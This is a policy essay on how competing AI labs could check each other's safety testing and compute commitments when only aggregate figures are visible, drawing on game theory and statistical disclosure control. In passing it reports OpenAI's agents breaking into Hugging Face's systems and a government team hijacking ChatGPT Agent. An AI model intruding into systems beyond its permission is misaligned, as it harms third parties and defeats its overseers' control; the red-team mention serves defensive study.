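# Checking whether rival AI labs keep shared safety practices when only overall figures are visible

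## What the labs have agreed, and who can see whether they keep it

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop the most capable AI models. They compete hard but have begun to make common safety promises, such as testing models before release and reporting how they use their computing power. A "shared practice" is any safety measure that several labs have agreed to follow, by pledge, contract or law. Verification means giving one party evidence it can trust that another is following an agreed rule. Harack (2026), an Oxford governance researcher, compared verification in *AI Verification* to arms control, where the other side's conduct is sensitive, only partly visible and sometimes disguised.

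Rival labs have a practical reason to want verification. A lab that delays a model for another month of testing loses a month to any competitor that does not, and it cannot see what its competitors are doing. OpenAI complained of this in a statement on 30 November 2026, writing that it was making "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As an example, it said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a real competitive cost.

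OpenAI had its own reasons to say this. It had been criticized all year for safety failures, and a lab that meant to cut corners would also want to say that its rivals left it no choice. But Amodei (2026), the chief executive of its main competitor, Anthropic, describes the same trap in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warns of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" and asks for industry-wide standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also proposes that every lab take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, because he thinks no one could verify a promise to slow down without them.

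### The White House Accord

The main agreement among the American labs is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.) NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

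Each company undertakes to run four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The named areas of concern are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure its models do not break into other systems.
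- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the faults it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that nobody had announced a way of enforcing it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing, so six companies may hire six auditors who look for different things. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to set standards. Mint reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already linked that promise to a proposal for common limits on how capable models may become, with perplexity,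 a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one yardstick.

The Accord had no deadlines until December. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House then published a timetable, which Stan (2026) set out three days later in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance by that date.

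These are mostly commitments to set things up, such as hiring an auditor. In January, a rival can find out whether Google or Meta has hired one, if the company says so. It will not learn what the auditor found, because the reports go to the audited company's board and none of the four layers sends them to the other signatories. Stan also observes that the timetable sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

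Some binding law applies alongside the Accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (October 2026) describes a wave of state laws on transparency plans and critical incident reports, an Illinois law on safety audits, and a new California process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering a similar federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. The European Union's AI Act already requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents. These laws give governments information about the labs, but they do much less to help a lab check whether its competitors are keeping to the Accord.

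### Two practices, and the gain from skimping

Compute reporting and safety testing make good test cases because a lab can cut back on either without anyone outside noticing at once.

Compute is the computing power a lab uses to train, run and study its models, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in the number of operations the chips perform. A compute report may state only how much a lab has. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, required developers to tell the US government about computing clusters large enough to train the most powerful systems, and to hand over safety test results, according to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A compute allocation disclosure reveals more because it breaks the total down by use, such as research, safety work and serving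 customers.

A lab gains by skimping on safety research because every chip-hour used for it is unavailable for training the next model or serving paying customers. The lab can devote less than it promised, or it can appear to keep the promise by counting ordinary product work as safety work, which takes no extra chip time. Because an accurate report may reveal a coming training run to competitors, a lab also has some reason to be vague even when it has done nothing wrong.

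OpenAI pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said the company had not kept the commitment. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed it in 2024. Outsiders could not tell from a percentage alone which of them was right.

Safety testing means trying to find out, before a model goes into use, whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, whether users can persuade it to ignore its safeguards, and whether it behaves as its developers intended. A lab that skimps on this testing mainly saves time. It can skimp even if it runs every test on its list, by giving testers two days when they need two weeks, and customers will see the same product either way.

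There is fair evidence that labs feel this pull:

- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees thought they had too little time to test properly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, which relays this, adds that labs were publishing safety reports months late or skipping them, and that xAI had missed its own deadline for one.
- In September 2026 the New York Times reported, from company emails, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Duball links the story to an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
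- When the White House was drafting an order on government review of new models in 2026, the draft allowed up to 90 days before release. Companies lobbied for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, and the final order settled on 30.

The newspaper stories rely on employees and leaked emails, mostly from one company. The lobbying suggests how much a few weeks matter to these firms, but it doesn't prove that any of them skimped.

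Some simple algebra shows when a lab would resist the temptation. Suppose two labs each decide whether to keep a practice, and neither sees the other's choice. Call the outcome in which both skimp zero. Let V be what a lab gains if both keep the practice, G what it gains by skimping while its rival complies, and L what it loses by complying while its rival skimps. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability p, then complying is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, and skimping is worth pG. Provided that V is larger than G, complying is the better choice when

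p > L / (V + L − G)

With V = 10, G = 4 and L = 6, the lab complies if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to comply. If fiercer competition raises L to 18, the lab needs to be more than 75% sure. If G is larger than V, the lab skimps even when it knows its rival will comply, and only a penalty or some other change in the payoffs will make it comply.

OpenAI and Amodei both write as though V were larger than G for their companies. A lab in that position is a conditional cooperator, meaning it keeps a burdensome rule only as long as others appear to keep it. Good information about rivals can therefore determine whether such a lab complies. Harack similarly argues that, for industry as a whole, a level playing field requires robust evidence that no one is secretly breaking the rules. It is harder to know whether the labs really are conditional cooperators, since a lab with G larger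 than V would publish the same essays.

### Four observers

A regulator, an auditor, a rival lab or the public could supply that information, depending on what each can see.

American federal regulators mostly see what labs choose to show them. Under the June 2026 order, companies may submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's explicit statement that it does not create mandatory licensing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent. The center's team found two new security holes and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. Voluntary access allowed serious testing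 of the product, but it could not show the government how well OpenAI had done its own testing, which is what a rival would want to know.

Auditors see the most, within limits that each lab negotiates. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that customer data and model architecture remain off limits. OpenAI's terms for its four outside assessors are tighter in places. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company will choose which staff one of them, Apollo Research, may speak to.

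Letting an outside body look inside the labs also doesn't guarantee that rivals learn what it found. In February and March 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how each company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise what METR published about it. METR was the one outside body that had looked inside four competing labs in the same few weeks, but it tried not to invite comparisons between them and did not rank them. It depends on the labs' goodwill, and without such terms there might have been no report. Still, the report does little to help a lab find out whether a particular competitor is keeping up the shared safety practices.

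A rival lab sees roughly what the public sees but understands it better. It can buy access to a competitor's released model, run its own tests, and read the system cards, which are reports that labs publish with their models to explain how they tested them. It may also learn something at the Accord's standards meetings. The public can read the same documents, along with summary scores such as those on OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that gives each model's results on harmful content, resistance to jailbreaks, factual errors and the handling of conflicting instructions.

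| Observer | What it can normally see of compute | What it can normally see of safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | What a lab volunteers or a particular law requires | Some models before release; incident reports where the law requires them |
| Auditor | Internal records, where its agreement with the lab allows | Internal models, test results and some staff; often cannot publish everything |
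| Rival lab | Published totals and outside estimates | Published reports; released models, which it can test itself |
| Public | Published totals and outside estimates | Published reports, often with redactions; summary scores |

Labs withhold the details partly for security and partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says some details could help malicious actors and others, such as compute and training information, are commercially sensitive. The other reason is competition law, since rivals that exchange plans may face an antitrust suit.

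### Two kinds of aggregate figure

Rivals usually see only an aggregate figure, a total or rate that combines many choices without showing the individual ones. Whether it combines choices across labs or within one lab matters a good deal to anyone checking compliance.

An industry-wide figure combines results from all the labs, so it can show that some models missed agreed tests without showing which labs released them. If the six signatories released 40 models in a year and a trade body announced that 36 had gone through the full set of agreed tests, the other four could all have come from one company, or one each from four companies.

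A single-lab figure combines data from one company's models, tests or workloads. OpenAI's 20% pledge is of this kind, and so are the perplexity results it has begun to publish. Everyone knows which lab the figure describes, but they can't see the conduct behind it. For example, a lab that used the same amount of compute in each half of a year could have devoted 35% of it to safety in the first half and 5% in the second, while hurrying to release a model. It could correctly report 20% for the year, even though it cut back safety work when that work was most needed.

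A rival that doubts a single lab's figure can ask that lab for a breakdown or an audit, but one that dislikes an industry-wide figure doesn't know which lab to question, and may decide to skimp too. Many real figures will have both defects, because the easiest way to produce an industry total is to add up what each lab reports about itself. Outsiders then can't tell which lab fell short, or whether the labs were counting the same things.

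## Reading an industry-wide figure: what it reveals and what it hides

Suppose five frontier labs have each agreed to run 20 safety tests a quarter. A trade body counts the tests but publishes only the total, which this quarter is 88 out of 100. A rival can get a rough idea from this total of whether any lab has broken the agreement, but hardly any idea of which one.

### Subtracting one's own share

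Call the labs A to E, and suppose A ran all 20 of its tests. Its four rivals must then account for all twelve missed tests, but there are still (15 × 14 × 13) / 6 = 455 ways to divide the misses among them. One rival may have missed all twelve, or each may have missed three. Members of the public don't know any single lab's count, so for them there are 1,820 possible divisions among the five labs.

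These divisions aren't all equally likely, but their number gives an idea of how little A can work out. A can be sure that at least one rival missed three or more tests, because four labs missing two each would make only eight. But it can be sure of very little about any particular rival. B, for example, missed no tests in 91 of the 455 divisions.

With only two labs, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. If A and B are supposed to run 40 tests between them, the total is 28, and A ran 20, then A knows that B ran eight. Government statisticians face the same problem when they publish totals about companies that want to keep their own figures private. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), collects their methods. Its chapter on tables of totals, sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, gives the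 example of two mining companies in one region, each of which can work out the other's turnover in this way. Statistical offices therefore normally want at least three contributors to any total they publish.

Three may not be enough if the contributors pool what they know. The chapter describes four companies, three of which could combine their figures to expose the fourth, as could a financial adviser working for all three. In the example of the five labs, if B had also run all its tests and compared notes with A, only 91 divisions would remain. If C also had a perfect record and joined them, there would be 13. If D did the same, they would know that E had missed all twelve. An auditor with A, B, C and D as clients could do the same calculation without any of the labs agreeing to pool anything.

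A company can subtract its own figure from an industry total to learn the combined figure for the others. Statisticians try to prevent this kind of disclosure, whereas labs that want to check on each other might welcome it. But six companies signed the White House Accord, so each would still not know the other five's individual figures, and competition law makes it risky for them to share those.

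### Telling a breach from ordinary slippage

A test may go missing without a breach, for example because a machine fails or a tester falls ill. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of going missing this way, independently of the others. The five labs will then miss five tests a quarter on average even when they all comply, and the number will vary by chance.

Suppose one lab deliberately skips five of its 20 tests, and the trade body raises an alarm whenever the total number of missing tests reaches a threshold. The false alarm rate is the chance that the alarm goes off when every lab has complied, and the detection probability is the chance that it goes off when there is a breach. The table gives both for four thresholds on the total, and for an alarm that goes off when any single lab misses five or more tests.

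| Alarm goes off at | False alarm rate | Chance of catching a lab that skips five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more misses in the total | 12.8% | 86% |
| 9 or more misses in the total | 6.3% | 71% |
| 10 or more misses in the total | 2.8% | 52% |
| 11 or more misses in the total | 1.1% | 34% |
| 5 or more misses by any one lab | 1.3% | 100% |

An alarm set at ten or more misses would go off falsely about once in nine years, but it would catch the cheating lab only about half the time. The lab accounts for five misses, so the alarm goes off only if the other 95 tests produce at least five more by accident, and on average they produce slightly fewer than that. Lowering the threshold to eight would catch the lab much more often, but it would also cause a false alarm about every two years.

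Separate records for each lab work far better than an industry-wide figure. A lab that complies misses about one test a quarter, and it misses five or more in only 0.26% of quarters. If five missed tests set off an alarm, the chance of a false alarm across all five labs is about 1.3% a quarter. A lab that skips five tests always sets off the alarm, and everyone can see which lab it is.

Subtracting its own tests from the total also helps A a little here, because it removes their share of the chance variation. If A privately raises an alarm whenever its four rivals miss nine or more tests between them, it has the same 52% chance of catching the culprit, but its false alarm rate falls from 2.8% to 1.8%.

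Twelve missing tests would be unusual if everyone had complied, since twelve or more would go missing in only about 0.4% of quarters. Exactly twelve are about 34 times as likely if one lab skipped five tests as if nobody skipped any. An outsider who had put the chance of such a breach at 10% beforehand should now put it at about 79%.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 5% rate of innocent misses. If the true rate is 8%, twelve or more tests will go missing in about one quarter in ten even when every lab complies, so the outsider has much less reason to be suspicious. Nobody knows the right rate for a new practice. An outsider could estimate it by averaging the first few quarters, but if some labs were skimping from the start, the average would include their skimping and make it look normal.

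### The square-root rule

A single breach is harder to detect from totals as more labs join. To see how much harder, suppose n labs each owe m tests, each test has probability q of going missing for innocent reasons, and one lab deliberately skips d tests.

One lab's innocent misses vary from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation, the usual measure of the size of chance variation, of

s = √(m × q × (1 − q))

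The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The innocent misses of n labs together therefore have a variance of n × s² and a standard deviation of s × √n. The breach itself adds d × (1 − q) misses on average, because the lab would have missed a few of the skipped tests anyway. This is the same number whether one looks at the lab's own record or at the total. Measured in standard deviations, then, the signal in the total is

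d × (1 − q) / (s × √n)

which is the signal in the lab's own record divided by the square root of n.

If each lab has 20 tests to run and innocently misses 5% of them on average, a breach of five skipped tests stands out by 4.9 standard deviations in the lab's own record. The same breach stands out by 2.2 standard deviations in the total for five labs and by only 1.1 in the total for 20 labs. An alarm on the 20-lab total with a false alarm rate of around 3% would catch the breach about one time in five.

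Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2023) uses the same reasoning to study cooperation in large groups. If each of N members complies but has a chance π of appearing not to, the number who appear to comply is roughly normally distributed, with mean (1 − π)N and standard deviation √(π(1 − π)N). As N grows, one member's cheating becomes too small to distinguish from the noise. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that large groups therefore need information about individuals, citing Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers and strictly monitors what each of them sells. They also say that either individual or group-wide information can work in small groups, and five or six labs make a small group. Pooling five labs weakens the signal by a factor of about 2.2, which is a serious loss, but the pooled figure is still of some use.

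Adding up the industry-wide figures over several quarters can recover what pooling loses. If the lab skips five tests every quarter, the extra misses grow in proportion to the number of quarters, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. After five quarters, the breach stands out in the accumulated total by as many standard deviations as it did in the lab's own record after one. But five quarters is a long time in this industry, and waiting doesn't help if the lab skips tests only in the quarter when it is rushing out a model.

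It may be better to reduce the number of innocent misses. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a group where nobody ever appears to cheat by accident, a single yes-or-no signal of whether anyone cheated can sustain cooperation however large the group is. The five labs couldn't eliminate accidents, but if they cut the rate from 5% to 1%, the trade body could set its alarm at five missing tests in total. The alarm would always catch a lab that skipped five, with a false alarm rate of about 0.3%. It would detect a breach at least as well as the five separate records, but it still wouldn't show which lab was responsible.

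### Why a total cannot point to the culprit

Game theorists have a precise way to describe this problem. Let P(y | A) be the probability that the published total is y when A alone skips five tests, and P(y | B) the probability of the same total when B alone skips five. The total depends only on the sum of what the labs do, and the sum is the same in both cases. So for every possible y,

P(y | A) = P(y | B)

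A total of 88, for instance, has a probability of about 9.5% whether A or B is the culprit, so seeing it shouldn't change a rival's view of which is more likely to be cheating. A rival that thought B twice as likely as A to cheat should still think so. After ten more quarters of totals, the rival might be almost certain that someone was skipping tests, but it would have learned nothing more about whether that was A or B.

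Identifiability means that breaches by different parties leave different traces, so an observer can tell who was responsible. The total here lacks this property, which is the central condition in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994). A "folk theorem" shows that players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than it could make itself alone, because each has something to lose by cheating. The paper extends this to players who can't see each other's actions and observe only a noisy public outcome. The condition is that, for any two players, there is some pattern of play in which no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other.

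Noticing a breach and identifying who committed it are separate requirements. The blog post *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), which relies on a survey by the economist David Pearce, describes one condition under which a player's different actions affect the public signal differently, so that others can reward or punish them, and another that makes it possible to tell one player's deviations from another's. The total from the five labs meets the first condition, if imperfectly, because skipping five tests makes low totals more likely. It fails the second because it doesn't distinguish between the labs. Pearce traces the inefficiency in an earlier model of a two-person partnership to the same failure, because the only way to enforce good behaviour was to punish both partners when output was low.

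Labs may still cooperate when the condition fails. The theorem shows that identifiability is enough for cooperation, given enough patience and some technical conditions, but not that it is necessary. Without it, though, the labs can't tell which lab to respond to. If A decides that the twelve missing tests justify withdrawing some favour from a rival, it has four rivals to choose from and no evidence for choosing one over another.

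The condition is also less demanding than it sounds, because breaches need not be distinguishable all the time. As the blog post explains, it is enough for each pair of players to have some pattern of play that separates them, which the players can use now and then. A rough equivalent for the labs would be to stagger their deadlines. If tests by A and C fell due in January and tests by B, D and E in February, and the trade body published a total for each month, a breach by A would look different from a breach by B. A would still look the same as C, but the labs could change the groups the next quarter. After a few changes, a lab that kept skipping tests would be the only one whose group always ran short. (This assumes that only one lab is cheating, and it would take longer with innocent misses in the way.)

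### Masking, weighting and shared shocks

The five-lab example makes totals look more useful by assuming that only shortfalls count, that all the labs are the same size, and that their accidents are independent.

If the published figure counts every test, a lab that does more than it owes can hide one that does less. Suppose each of five labs owes 20 tests, but A runs 25 and B runs 15. The total is still 100, although B has broken the agreement. The trade body can prevent this by counting no more than 20 tests from any lab. A subtler form of masking is harder to prevent. Suppose four labs improve their procedures until they never miss a test by accident, and in the same quarter the fifth starts to skip five on purpose. The total number of missing tests will be about six, where it used to be about five, and outsiders will conclude that nothing has changed, although one lab has begun to cheat.

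Differences in lab size also make an industry-wide figure harder to read. Suppose one lab releases most of the models and owes 60 of the 100 tests, while four small labs owe ten each. If the figure is the percentage of all tests completed, it falls by five points whether a small lab skips half its tests or the large lab skips a twelfth of its own. If the trade body instead averages the five labs' completion rates, the small lab's breach lowers the figure by ten points and the large lab's by less than two. Neither method is wrong, but a rival can't interpret the figure without knowing which one the trade body uses.

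An industry-wide rate can move in the opposite direction from every lab's own rate if the labs' shares of the required tests change. For example, a careful lab might run 90% of the 20 tests it owes while a careless one runs 50% of its 80, so together they run 58 out of 100. The next quarter, the careful lab owes 80 tests and runs 80% of them, while the careless one owes 20 and runs 40%. Both labs have got worse, but the industry-wide rate has risen from 58% to 72%.

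A total can also nearly reveal the figure of a large enough contributor. The sdcTools chapter gives the hypothetical example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover, so the published total is almost the same as that company's own figure. In another example, the total is 100,000 and the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The second can subtract its own figure and conclude that the first contributes at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. If labs published a total for the compute they spend on safety, two large companies might learn a good deal about each other in the same way. Small labs would have much more privacy. In the second example, the remaining companies contribute 1,000 between them, so if they all stopped contributing, the total would fall by only 1%.

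An industry-wide figure can also change because of a shock that hits everyone at once. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, which depends on their combined output and on random changes in demand that they can't observe directly. The price can fall because customers bought less or because a member secretly produced more, and it looks the same either way. In the model, the firms can work out that nobody has cheated, but they still have to treat a low price as a reason for a price war, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. Green and Porter note that their account wouldn't apply to an industry with completely accurate and current figures for each firm's market share.

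For the five labs, a shared shock might be a fault in testing software that they all rent. If the fault makes each lab miss two tests, ten will be missing before any ordinary slippage, and an alarm set at ten will go off. Five separate records would show whether every lab had fallen short by a similar amount or one lab had missed six tests while the others missed one each. The total could be ten in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

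Shared shocks also make the square-root rule too optimistic, because they don't cancel out across labs the way independent accidents partly do. If the shared part of each lab's misses has standard deviation t, the variance of the total is n × s² + n² × t². In a large group the second term dominates, and the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Even with five labs, a shared shock with a standard deviation of one test per lab cuts the signal in the total from 2.2 standard deviations to about 0.9.

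It is less clear how much such noise discourages cooperation in practice. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reviews laboratory experiments in which one group cooperated less as the public signal became noisier, while others earned at least as much with imperfect signals as with perfect ones.

### When the untested model is the one that matters

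A single lab's overall figure can also hide which models it skipped. If a lab tests 19 of its 20 models, it reports 95% whichever model it left out. That could be a small speech transcription model or the most capable model the company has ever built. A lab in a hurry is more likely to skip the most capable model, because its tests take longest and delaying it costs the most.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a reason to focus on a lab's most capable model. In their model of an AI race, two firms choose how fast to develop their capabilities while a safety threshold, which stands for the progress of alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more capable firm is above that threshold, and is zero when that firm is at or below it. By this reasoning, if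 a lab had 19 models below the threshold and one above it, rivals would learn nothing about the danger they were in from tests of the 19.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for the two to keep to a slower pace. The model is highly simplified, with just two firms and no direct cost of development. But labs do keep their most capable models in-house for a while, and a testing rate that covers only released models would leave those out. To interpret a 95% testing rate, a rival needs to know which models the lab counted, and a count weighted by capability would be more informative than one that treats every model alike.

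### What a total is good for

The total is most useful for spotting a general decline. Suppose each of the five labs starts skipping two tests a quarter. The separate records probably won't look alarming, because the chance that any lab reaches five misses is only about 26%. But the total is now ten tests short even before any accidental misses, so an alarm set at ten is certain to go off. This reverses the rule for a single breach. When every lab slips by the same amount, the signal in the total, relative to the noise, grows with the square root of the number of labs. Anyone with the separate records could add them up and see the same decline, but the total alone is enough to detect it.

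The industry-wide total can also show a trend, as long as the tests each lab owes stay the same. If every lab complies, the total will average 95 and typically vary by about two either way, so a drop from 95 to 92 in one quarter means little. An average over four quarters varies only half as much, so if the yearly figure falls from 95 to 92, something has probably changed. Rivals that fear the practice is collapsing would want to know whether the cause is a shared difficulty, such as harder tests or a shortage of testers, or several labs starting to cut corners.

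The trade body can find out more easily than they can, because it already has the five records. An alarm at ten misses is poor evidence for accusing anyone, but if an alarm only prompts the trade body to check the records, it can tolerate more false alarms. With a threshold of eight, it would have an 86% chance of catching a lab that skips five tests, and would check the records needlessly about once every two years.

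The closer look need not cover every lab. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient players can cooperate even in large groups if the conduct of a few randomly chosen members is revealed each period. If the trade body opened two of the five labs' records at random each quarter, a lab that skipped five tests would have a 40% chance of exposure each time, regardless of its rivals' conduct or the industry total.

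## Writing a practice so that compliance can be counted

The trade body in the five-lab example could count missed tests because everyone agreed what a test was and how many each lab had to run. Real commitments are rarely so exact. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Researchers who later tried to count how many the companies had kept first had to decide what the commitments meant.

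### How the 2023 pledges fared

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the White House text, and wrote criteria for each one. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described.

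The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The average for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, was 35%, and two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they had covered every risk the commitment named.

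Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The two figures differ because they list Palantir among the companies scoring zero in the text but give it all three points in the full score sheet.

Loose wording makes such slips easy. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, since companies earned about half the points. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on ambiguity in the commitments. For example, Meta got its point for "protecting children" by working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there.

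The scores measure what companies published, so a company can score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't publish what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies have the best excuse for silence on weight security, where details could help a thief, so the low score there probably understates what they were doing. The scores also don't show whether any company did more because it had signed.

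### From a pledge to a rule

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A trade body that wants to count compliance needs to settle six things that a commitment like "We will test models before release" leaves open: whom the rule binds, what event triggers the duty, what the company must do, by when, what record proves it, and the denominator, which is the number of tests companies owed.

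The 2023 commitments show how a rule can go wrong in defining which companies and models it covers. Companies that build frontier models and companies that mostly use other companies' models signed nearly the same text, though some of the duties made little sense for the second group. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a lab that released the world's second-best model had no obligations for it. For companies that joined in September, the threshold was the company's own best model, so a lab could still release a slightly weaker model with a dangerous new skill without being covered. It would be safer to cover every model that exceeds either an agreed amount of training compute or an agreed score on a capability index.

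"Release" is ambiguous because a lab may give a model to its own staff, then to a few customers, and only months later to the public. The duty should begin at the first step, so the trigger could be the first use by anyone outside the teams that train and test the model.

If the rule only says "test", a lab could comply with an afternoon's work, so the rule can name the 20 tests and set a minimum effort, say ten working days for each model. The lab must also run the tests on the final version, since late training can change how a model behaves. The rule could require the lab to finish a week before the trigger, which leaves time to act on a bad result.

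Outsiders may be unable to check a promise even when it includes a number and a deadline. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future ones more capable. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides which research is forbidden and which is exempt as safety work. The blogger still believes that something really moved, because Anthropic had already described a delay in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

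A good record is therefore made at the time of the event, held by someone other than the lab, or hard for the lab to falsify. For each test, the lab could file a dated entry with the trade body, including a fingerprint of the model (a short code computed from the model's file, which changes if the file does).

The denominator is the easiest part to forget. In the White House scoring, the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. A lab could raise its score the same way on purpose. Suppose it has four covered models and owes 80 tests, but skips the fourth model and runs only 60. If it calls that model a "research preview" and leaves it out, it can report 60 out of 60 instead of 60 out of 80. To prevent this, labs would have to register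 models before they know which ones they will be in a hurry to use.

The finished rule might read:

> A company must register a model with the trade body as soon as the model exceeds the agreed training compute or the agreed capability score. It must run all 20 agreed tests on the final version, over at least ten working days, and finish at least seven days before anyone outside the training and testing teams uses the model. It must file a dated record of each test within two days. Every registered model that goes into use adds 20 to the number of tests required, whether or not the company ran them.

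This is much longer than the pledge, and lawyers would make it longer still. Someone also has to keep the list of 20 tests current, because a lab could fully comply while a new danger appeared that none of them covered. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they consider how to define the research a slowdown should restrict. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work and that reasonable experts would apply similarly. Where the boundary is unclear, they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that should be restricted. Before anyone signs a testing rule, its drafters could try it out with little effort by giving two people the same ten difficult cases and seeing how often they agree.

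Precision can also make a promise harder to keep. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in February 2026 the company replaced the pledge with goals that it publishes and grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A vague pledge would probably have survived, because nobody could have told when Anthropic was breaking it.

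### Inputs, activities and outcomes

The testing rule counts an activity. Labs could instead agree on limits on an input, such as compute, or an outcome, such as model capability.

Compute is an attractive thing to count because chips are expensive physical objects, and a lab can log what each one is doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) builds a proposal on such logs and lists ways to cheat it. A limit on compute can also take effect before a dangerous model exists. But labs keep learning to do more with the same chips. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had estimated far more. A limit based on those estimates might not have slowed Anthropic.

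Requiring activities is fairer to a lab than requiring results, because the lab can't know in advance what its tests will find. But a lab that promises to run 20 tests can run them all, learn that the model is dangerous and release it anyway. Some developers deal with this by naming in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes how these developers then connect their test results to decisions about development and release.

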